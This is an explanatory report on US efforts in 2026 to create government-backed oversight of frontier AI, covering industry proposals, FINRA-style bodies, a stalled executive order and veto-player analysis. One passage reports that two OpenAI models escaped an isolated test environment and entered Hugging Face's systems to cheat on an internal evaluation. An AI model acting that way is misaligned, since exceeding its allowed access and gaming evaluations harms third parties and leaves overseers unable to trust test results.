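# Is industry agreement enough to create government-backed AI oversight?

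## What does government-backed AI oversight mean, and who has to agree to it?

Government-backed AI oversight is the supervision of AI developers under rules that a government can enforce. The supervisor may be a public agency or a private body under an agency's control. The debate mostly concerns frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them. In the United States, those companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind.

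In the summer of 2026 the heads of these three laboratories each called in writing for outside oversight of frontier models. Meanwhile, Trump administration officials were circulating a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which an industry funds and partly runs, and which sets and enforces rules for its members. The draft then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By late September the three companies were planning their own standards body without government oversight, under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

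So leading companies can publicly ask for oversight and still not get it, partly because "oversight" and "agreement" each mean several different things.

### Five degrees of government backing

The table runs from the weakest government backing to the strongest.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who inspects | What refusal costs a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own promise | The company | The company | The company, or outsiders it lets in | Bad publicity |
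| A joint industry standard | The member companies | The members | The members, or auditors they accept | At most, its membership |
| A pledge to a government | Companies and officials, by negotiation | Usually each side bears its own costs | A government office, within the agreed terms | Official displeasure, but no legal penalty |
| A private body under an agency | The body, subject to the agency's veto | The industry | The body's staff | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business |
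| A public agency that can block a release | The agency, under a statute | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | The agency | The right to release the model |

Much outside testing of frontier models has depended on companies' own promises. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, July 2026) described a system in which each company decides, release by release, whether to give testers access under a non-disclosure agreement, so a tester who causes trouble has no right to see the next model.

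The main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members coordinate how they manage risk. Every major American laboratory except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to it, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. But the Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. SAFA would do more, such as accrediting auditors, but it would still be a joint industry standard because no law would require companies to join.

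Federal policy has mostly settled on pledges to government. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that told officials to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, already had voluntary agreements with major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). In October the White House and some of the leading companies added a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment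 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation.

Opinions differ on what such pledges are worth. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) credited the June order with creating the framework for a workable regime but faulted Trump for leaving it optional. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned that if policymakers treat voluntary commitments as a permanent solution, they could end up with a decade of such commitments and no enforceable accountability.

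A supervised private body can penalize firms that refuse to comply. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Lawfare defines this type of body by compulsory membership, industry funding, and an agency that can direct or veto what the body does. The body's rules have the force of law for its members. In 2022, FINRA permanently barred 227 people from the industry, suspended another 328 and imposed $54.5 million in fines, according to *Who Watches the Watchers?* (Frank-Holzner, 2025).

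No federal agency has a general power to block the release of an AI model. Such a power is often compared to that of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. But the line between that kind of agency and a supervised private body is less clear than the table suggests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that people use the phrase "AI FINRA" for anything from a body that writes evaluation standards to one that suspends releases and imposes fines. It adds that these powers do not all raise the same constitutional problems.

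Only the last two rows of the table are fully government-backed as defined here. A proposal can also move between rows. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted companies to submit models voluntarily at first, with submission becoming mandatory once the tests had been shown to work. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for this but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" from one stage to the other. Without a roadmap, submission could remain voluntary indefinitely.

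California passed an enforceable law, SB 53, without needing federal consent. The law, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examined a year after its passage, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows the state to seek penalties if they do not. The companies write much of the content, and no official can block a release under the law.

### What "the industry agrees" can mean

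The loosest form of industry consensus is agreement that some kind of oversight should exist. The reaction to Hassabis's proposal in July was largely of this kind. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk thought it "a good starting point for discussions". None of these remarks committed anyone to a particular rule.

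Agreement on a design is harder to reach, because it means settling who pays, who tests and who sees the results. Hassabis proposes that the leading laboratories fund the new body. Nguyen and colleagues also favour a new institution, but they oppose using industry money to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and would put it towards shared testing tools instead. They also ask what happens when a test produces a finding that the government has to classify, a problem that FINRA has never faced. Even the founders of SAFA had not settled whether it should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, as Li (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, citing The Information.

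In the most demanding kind of consensus, companies are willing to lobby for a specific bill or order, and to keep lobbying after legislators remove a clause they like or add one they dislike. A public essay is poor evidence of this willingness because writing one takes little effort. A company's response to changes in the text is better evidence.

Who counts as "the industry" also matters. The leading laboratories have the models and the staff who understand them, so their cooperation makes any testing regime far easier to run. But other businesses influence officials too. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most frontier models run on, and Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, publicly opposed a new regulator. Li links the stalling of the draft order to their opposition. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, overlap with the laboratories. Google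 is both, and Microsoft also develops its own models. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, worry that a standard written by their closed competitors could become a barrier to entry. Investors stand to gain or lose from any rule and can fund campaigns for or against it.

None of these groups has a formal vote. Their agreement counts to the extent that it changes the mind of somebody who does.

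### Who has to consent in the United States

Political scientists call the people with such a vote "veto players". Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines them as the individual or collective decision-makers who must agree to a change in the status quo. He counts three for a federal statute: the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, although two-thirds of each chamber can override a presidential veto. In his theory, change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart, whether or not the change would be good.

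An AI statute needs the agreement of more than three actors. Senators can hold up a bill by filibuster, and ending one takes three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 votes, so an important bill normally needs support from the minority party. Bills also go through committees first, and most that fail there never reach a floor vote, although committees are not veto players in Tsebelis's strict sense. He gives the example of the Clinton administration's health care plan, which committees rewrote in so many contradictory ways that its supporters abandoned it.

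Courts can later undo what everyone else has agreed. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that litigates against regulation, argued that FINRA violates the Constitution's rules on appointing officials and that an AI body modeled on it would too (WLF, 2026). This is one litigant's position, not settled law, but opponents of an AI regulator could use the argument in court.

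A president can issue an executive order without Congress, but usually seeks agreement within the executive branch first. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide for members of Congress, describes the usual process. The White House budget office circulates a draft to the agencies, which commonly argue over the wording through three rounds of comments. Justice Department lawyers then check its legality, the White House staff secretary makes sure the president's other advisers agree, and the president decides. Presidents can skip these steps without legal consequence. Even so, many offices can have a stake. Trump assigned three departments to design the voluntary framework of June 2026, in consultation with a fourth and with senior White House staff.

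The president also has to agree, and his agreement can't be assumed. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the June order on 21 May, at an Oval Office event with technology executives, but cancelled because he disliked the text, PBS reported. He told reporters that he did not want to risk the American lead over China. Even that version was described as a voluntary collaboration.

### What an executive order can do without a new statute

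A president can tell federal agencies what to do, offer companies a voluntary programme and set conditions on what the government buys. To bind private companies, as Richards explains, an order must draw on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated by statute. In the leading case, *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

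Existing statutes can support some government oversight of AI. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct certain private production for national defence, and Trump used it in 2020 to keep meat processors running during the pandemic. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 relied on the same act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety-test results to the government. The order gave duties to more than 50 federal entities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as any president can do with a predecessor's executive order.

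An executive order also cannot create powers that no statute grants. When Trump issued an order against state AI laws, the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that the Justice Department would still need a federal statute or a constitutional provision to challenge such a law in court. The same limit applies to a supervised AI body. Congress has expressly empowered the SEC to hand powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Lawfare notes that Congress has also used this model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, so Kahn overstates the case in writing that the SEC is the only federal agency with such powers. In each case Congress legislated for a particular industry, and it has passed no such law for AI. A president could probably set up a voluntary AI standards body by order, but compulsory membership, with fines for those who refuse, almost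 certainly needs an act of Congress.

### Why several likely approvals can add up to an unlikely one

Suppose a proposal needs the consent of five veto players, each of whom agrees with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. Raising each player's probability to 0.8 nearly doubles that chance, to 0.33. Making one player certain to agree, while the other four stay at 0.7, raises it only to 0.24. For an even chance that all five agree, each would have to agree with a probability of about 0.87.

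These numbers are only illustrative. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of multiplication famous in *Implementation*, their 1973 study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, and it seemed to show that hardly any federal programme should succeed. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, replied that the probabilities have no empirical basis and that the result depends on the assumptions. In the example above, if every player who refuses gets a second, independent chance to agree, each 0.7 becomes 0.91 and the overall chance rises to 0.62.

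The weakest assumption is that the players decide independently. Members of the president's party in Congress often follow the White House, and a frightening accident could change everyone's position at once. If all five players always decided alike, the chance that all would agree would be 0.7, the same as for one of them. Tsebelis describes a related effect he calls absorption, in which a player whose preferences lie between those of two others will accept any change they both accept, and so adds no further obstacle. Dependence can also lower the chance of agreement. If every concession that wins over one player loses another, each might agree seven times in ten without all five ever agreeing at once. The value of industry support therefore depends heavily on whether it moves several veto players in the same direction.

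### Sufficient, necessary or merely helpful

A condition is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome, and necessary if the outcome cannot happen without it. Many conditions are neither, but make the outcome more likely.

In 2026, three heads of leading laboratories called for oversight, but the draft order still stalled. That failure shows only that the loosest kind of industry consensus is not sufficient. Agreement on a single text across the whole industry, including Meta and Nvidia, has not been tested. Even that could not guarantee success, because every veto player could still refuse.

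Whether companies must consent depends on how strongly the government backs the oversight. Promises, joint standards and pledges require their consent. Once a law creating a supervised body with compulsory membership, or an agency that can block releases, is in force, a company's refusal has no legal effect, which is much of the reason for wanting such a law. But a determined industry may be able to stop the law from passing, which would make its consent necessary in practice though not in law.

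The remaining possibility is that company support helps but is not enough. In the worked example, if company support raised each veto player's probability of agreeing from 0.7 to 0.8, the proposal would be much more likely to pass, but it would still fail two times out of three.

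## What have the leading AI companies agreed to?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and revoke the licence of any developer that broke safety standards. Two months later Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, which included having outside experts help test their models before release and guarding the models against theft. Congress did not create the agency, and the commitments carried no penalties.

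Asking for regulation was not new in 2026, but that year the heads of three rival laboratories each published a design for it, all within about five weeks. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called them "remarkably similar prescriptions". All three men want outsiders to test frontier models and the United States to take the lead. They differ most on what should happen when a model fails the test.

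### The three proposals

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. The essay uses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as its model for AI oversight. Amodei explained that Anthropic had previously backed only transparency laws because nobody could yet say exactly how the risks would appear, and a law written too early might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test the most powerful models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

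Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework with the essay, and it is more cautious than the essay about letting an agency block releases. Anthropic presents that power as one of several options and says policymakers could start with something lighter, whereas Axios described Amodei's agency as able to stop a release "from Day 1". Under the framework's main option, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it had corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, and it might be allowed to act only on the findings of the developer or an outside evaluator, not on its own judgement of the risk. That would make the choice of evaluator very important, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the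 best ones to developers at random.

Demis Hassabis followed on 14 July with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a federally overseen standards body like FINRA, funded mostly by industry. Models that scored above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks would count as "Frontier-class", and developers would voluntarily share them up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that laboratories could not train their models to pass them, and it could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Hassabis set no date for making review mandatory and did not say who would decide that the tests were ready. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*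 (2026), that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman called for a US-led international forum that would set standards, assess risks and give access to the technology to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Axios interpreted this as a plan to certify both countries and companies. One of his models was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) pointed out that inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, whereas outsiders can see very little of how a company trains a model by looking at a data centre. Analysts at Brookings wanted the G7 governments to accept the companies' offer to help set standards, provided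 the results were enforceable and civil society took part.

In a separate blueprint from early June, OpenAI proposes that the United States make evaluation by CAISI, the federal testing office, mandatory for the most capable models. But CAISI's role would be to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

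| | Anthropic (Amodei) | Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | OpenAI (Altman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Government money or a pooled fund for evaluators | Mostly the industry | At home, testing by a government office |
| Legal force | Mandatory tests, with options for fines and blocked releases | Voluntary at first, later a condition of entering the US market | At home, mandatory tests without a veto; abroad, access for those who follow the rules |
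| Scope | Large developers, by computing power and by revenue or research spending | Any model above benchmark thresholds | The handful of laboratories with the most capable systems |
| Timing | Outside evaluation within six months of a law | Review up to 30 days before release | Called in September for Congress to act before it adjourned |
| Open models | No exemption for large developers | Covered if frontier-class, whatever their origin | Frontier rules should not become a policy on open models |

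Axios credited all three with proposing bodies that can limit access to dangerous systems, but this is misleading for OpenAI's domestic plan. Under that plan, CAISI could not stop the release of a model it found too dangerous, though OpenAI could face penalties for breaking other safety obligations. Hassabis's body could eventually block a release, as could the agency in Anthropic's main option. A legislator who wanted a bill that all three companies had already asked for would have to leave out the power to block releases or persuade OpenAI to accept it.

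The companies also disagree about pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. OpenAI wants a federal framework to replace state laws on frontier safety. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest in its own framework, and only for the specific functions that Congress had taken over. Hassabis did not address pre-emption in his essay.

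The plans also differ on models that a company has built but not released. A review 30 days before release comes too late if a model does damage while its developer is still testing it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Anthropic's framework would require reports every six months that also cover any substantially riskier models in internal use. By September, OpenAI wanted a duty to notify the victims of such break-ins, as Chris Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, explained in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

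### Who endorsed the Hassabis plan

Hassabis's essay drew more public support than the other two. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Altman and Musk all welcomed it, and Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall". Kahn also lists as supporters Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft AI; Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block; and Aaron Levie of the cloud storage company Box. Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, adds the investors Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent".

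Dorsey and Levie support Hassabis's plan, but they do not run frontier laboratories, so the body would be unlikely to test any model of theirs. Clark also praised the plan, then claimed that everyone at the frontier now agrees that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards. That is probably true of the three laboratories, but it falls well short of agreement on Hassabis's plan because it does not include any power to enforce the standards.

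Musk's endorsement barely lasted past the following week. In an interview published on 23 July, he proposed that rival companies review each other's models for a week or two before release, because "competitors can keep each other honest". He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was safe to release. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he would involve the government only when a company was ignoring a security problem that others had raised. His own company, xAI, had not joined the Frontier Model Forum.

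David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, saw merit in the plan mainly because he thought it was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. That is a reason to prefer an industry body to Amodei's agency, and someone who accepts it might well oppose Hassabis's later, mandatory stage.

OpenAI did not adopt the plan either. The day after Hassabis published it, Lehane (2026) credited him with "thoughtful ideas" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, but argued that the federal government should lead the testing and that CAISI should be strengthened to do so. CAISI is a different institution from the one Hassabis proposed and has a different source of funding.

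### Why Meta, Nvidia and open-model developers stood apart

On 24 July Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Four days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Axios, in *AI's manifesto war* (2026), summarised their shared fear as one of "gatekeepers". Hugging Face gave some support to Huang's point in July, when it said it had used a Chinese model to fight off a cyberattack because safeguards on American models had hampered its defence.

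Their businesses also differ from those of the three laboratories. Nvidia gains when many developers buy its chips, and would lose sales if a regulator slowed all frontier AI development. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give models away, as it did with Llama. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and lose customers to free models of similar quality.

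The rules would be harder on developers of open models. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards after release. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a regulator can act only before release. Open models would therefore need stricter testing to achieve the same protection, and small developers have fewer lawyers and security staff to handle it. The problem became more pressing in July with the arrival of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model nearly as capable as the leading American ones. Hassabis would apply his rules to such models, but a condition on entering the US market is difficult to enforce against a file that anyone can copy.

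But the two camps overlap. Huang organised a letter supporting open models, and Google and OpenAI signed it along with Meta and Microsoft. Amodei wanted tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help Chinese developers catch up, but he did not ask for a blanket ban on open models. OpenAI argues that most open models compete on cost and control, well behind the frontier, and so would fall outside frontier rules, though this argument is weaker for a model like Kimi K3.

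### What the companies did when California wrote actual bills

The companies disagreed about an earlier attempt at regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators made many of them, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. Amodei now writes that he had "mixed feelings" about the bill.

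Fifteen months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to require licences, OpenAI opposed the most serious bill available, even though that bill did not require them. OpenAI argued that rules of this kind belonged to the federal government. That is consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he asked for a federal agency, but Congress was not close to creating one.

SB 53, which became law in 2025, is milder. It mainly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, while warning that its threshold might miss some powerful models. Lehane now says that OpenAI "has supported" the law. But while the bill was before the legislature, he asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California by complying with European rules or a federal agreement, which falls well short of an endorsement. Chamber of Progress,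 a trade group whose corporate partners have included Google, opposed the bill, arguing that "its transparency mandates carry serious risks", as Transformer reported in *What the EU code of practice actually requires*.

The same pattern appears across the states. CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Companies may support only what they already do, or legislators may weaken bills until the companies stop objecting. Either way, these laws are poor evidence that companies would accept a rule that changed their behaviour much.

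In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including ones on independent safety assessment and on standards for AI auditors. Lehane acknowledged that the company had earlier declined to back some of them, and he attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could not affect the text or the vote. It could still influence the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047.

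### The dispute over a capability limit

By late 2026 the discussion had shifted from testing to whether laboratories should stop at some level of capability until their safeguards catch up. Such a limit requires a way to measure capability, and on 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported this as a proposal for the whole industry.

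Under Pachocki's proposal, each laboratory would commit not to go below a certain perplexity until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Better models have lower perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the tokens (words or fragments of words) in a text. For a text of N tokens, let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. The loss is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and the perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

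Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but said a complete regime would need to mitigate the drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Laboratories measure loss after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems by rewarding successful attempts. Two models with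 the same loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and a company could stay within a loss limit while using reinforcement learning to make its models more capable.

This is a serious problem with the measure, but both companies now say they want some limit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's newest principles for legislation, which include a speed limit to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human control. Amodei wants his limit in law, while Pachocki proposes limits that each laboratory would adopt for itself.

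The choice of measure also decides whom a law covers. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations. In December Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California counts later fine-tuning as well as the first training run, so the law may still cover these models. But Anthropic's own framework uses a threshold ten times lower, and the disclosure suggests a reason, since models trained with less than 10^26 operations can still advance the frontier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's review of OpenAI's June blueprint, had already identified measurement as a weak point, finding that OpenAI had worked out pre-emption in far more detail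 than measurement methods or thresholds.

### Concern about risk or commercial advantage?

In August, Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning using fear of AI to obtain rules that favour Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. The suspicion has some basis. The largest laboratories already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require. Controls on chips for China would hold back some of their cheapest competitors. Pre-emption, which OpenAI had specified in detail, would spare it from complying with a different law in each state. In April, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed some of OpenAI's policy ideas but contrasted them with its executives' support for a political committee that promotes industry-friendly AI policy, according to Fortune (2026).

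But the charge doesn't fit some of the proposals well. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending, so a small start-up would be exempt. Companies that complied could still be sued, and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for those terms.

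Other evidence also points to real concern. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer view of its position, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting "a real cost". More than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a July petition asking Washington to build international tools for slowing AI development if it starts to move beyond human control. Many signatories presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown.

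A more ordinary motive is predictability. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. After that, companies could no longer assume that they would be left alone if there were no regulator. Lehane complained in July that testing needed to be "consistent and repeatable". A company can want clear rules whatever it believes about catastrophe, and its enthusiasm may fade if officials stop intervening.

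These motives are compatible, and each leads a company to support testing, but they lead to different positions on rules that go against its interests. On the evidence so far, Anthropic's stated position goes further than OpenAI's in accepting such rules, because it allows for a regulator that can block the company's releases. Neither company has yet had to defend such a rule in a federal bill that was close to passing.

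## Why did the 2026 plan for a federally supervised AI standards body stall?

In mid-August 2026, White House officials told several companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, about a plan for an AI standards body that the government would supervise. It was the closest the companies had come to having a specific federal proposal to support or oppose. The plan had already stalled by early September, and 张 reported in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*, for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, that none of the leading companies had publicly taken a side by then. Anthropic declined to give an official position, although its co-founder Jack Clark had praised the general idea in July. OpenAI and Google did not reply to questions.

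The signed documents and public remarks are solid evidence, but most accounts of what happened inside the White House come from anonymous sources and don't always match.

### A cancelled signing in May

Trump had already refused to sign one AI order that year, on 21 May. That version would have given the government 90 days to review frontier models, according to PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days. Politico reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had talked him out of the May signing in a single phone call on the day of the ceremony. Trump's stated reason was the American lead over China. Sacks may have given him that reason or only reminded him of it.

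Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, sees a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after officials talk to the industry. The May episode fits this pattern only loosely. The review got shorter, but officials had described even the 90-day version as a voluntary collaboration. The episode still shows that Trump was willing to reject a fairly mild text and then sign a milder one, two months before anyone reported a draft order for a standards body.

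### The plan for an AI version of FINRA

Demis Hassabis presented his idea for a body modelled on FINRA to White House officials over the summer, according to a government official cited by 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026). Some senior officials took it up. A draft executive order circulating in the administration in August called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to two people cited by The Information who had seen the draft.

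The officials wanted the body to test advanced models for risks before developers deployed them widely. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms and about 630,000 registered representatives, but it has almost no part in approving new investment products. An AI body that tested each major model before release would have had FINRA's structure but a job closer to a product regulator's. Someone comfortable with FINRA could reasonably have had reservations about such a body.

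The administration also had to decide which agency would supervise the body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly involved in a proposal to put it under the SEC, which already reviews FINRA's rules. The SEC has decades of experience supervising a private regulator but none testing AI models. CAISI, which OpenAI wanted to lead the testing, can test models but has no power to punish anyone. If a new body had been created under the SEC, CAISI could have become its technical adviser or competed with it for the few people who know how to evaluate frontier models.

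Other people close to Trump wanted no government supervisor. Sacks proposed copying the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, whose ratings are voluntary. On the *All-In* podcast of 21 August, he argued that the film industry had prevented more intrusive government intervention by promoting standards. He had seen some merit in Hassabis's plan in July but strongly opposed a government regulator, which he compared to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He believed Elon Musk supported the ratings idea, though Musk did not respond when reporters asked.

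So officials were choosing between two industry-run schemes. The schemes differed in more than the amount of self-regulation, though Constantin concludes that officials disagreed only about that. Congress can give a supervised body legal power over its members, and an agency can overrule it. A ratings scheme works only as long as companies submit their models and customers care about the label. Some critics opposed the FINRA plan because they feared that voluntary standards and pre-release tests, once customary, would end up in binding regulations.

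### Zuckerberg's telephone call

Trump and Mark Zuckerberg spoke by telephone during the week of 17 August. The call became public in early September, and two anonymous sources gave different accounts of it. A senior White House official with direct knowledge of the conversation said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person said that Trump had placed the call and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to change course, but argued only that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's approach to AI. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) described that approach as "light-touch". Meta declined to comment, and a White House spokesman said only that the administration was trying to balance innovation and safety.

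The accounts are compatible, because Zuckerberg could have said that he disliked the plan and then asked for sympathetic appointees in case it went ahead. An official who favoured the plan would have a motive to blame an outsider for its troubles, and an ally of Zuckerberg would have a motive to play down his influence. Even if Zuckerberg only asked for sympathetic appointees, that would have mattered, because a regulator whose leaders see little need for regulation may do very little.

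It also matters who initiated the call. Zuckerberg had already argued in an essay that any policy delaying a model's release, even by a month, would seriously endanger America's lead over China. If Trump made the call, he was consulting someone whose views were already public, and he could have called others to hear the case for the plan.

By 28 August the trade publication Digitimes had reported that the draft had stalled (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). The call, Sacks's podcast and the report of the stall all fell within about two weeks, so we can't tell much from their order about which of them mattered. But 张 wrote in early September that officials were still discussing the plan and that Zuckerberg's objection had not caused them to shelve it.

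According to further reports in September, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia lobbied against the plan, as did Zuckerberg. Huang's dislike of a new regulator was public. Musk's position is less clear, because in July he praised Hassabis's framework and then proposed peer review among rival laboratories instead.

### The laboratories plan their own body

The White House also reportedly asked the laboratories to agree among themselves first. Waiting for agreement could help avoid imposing an unworkable design, but it also lets any company whose agreement the president thinks necessary block an executive order that formally needs only his consent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to agree, but if the request also included Meta, which opposed the plan, it was close to a refusal.

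On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, with the working name SAFA, was to accredit auditors, but its founders had not yet settled its role in testing, who else could join, or what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

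SAFA's founders dropped the federal oversight that Hassabis had proposed. This let them proceed without waiting for Trump, but they also gave up the main source of authority over companies that don't join. SAFA might expel a member, but it could do nothing to Meta or xAI if they never joined, except perhaps embarrass them.

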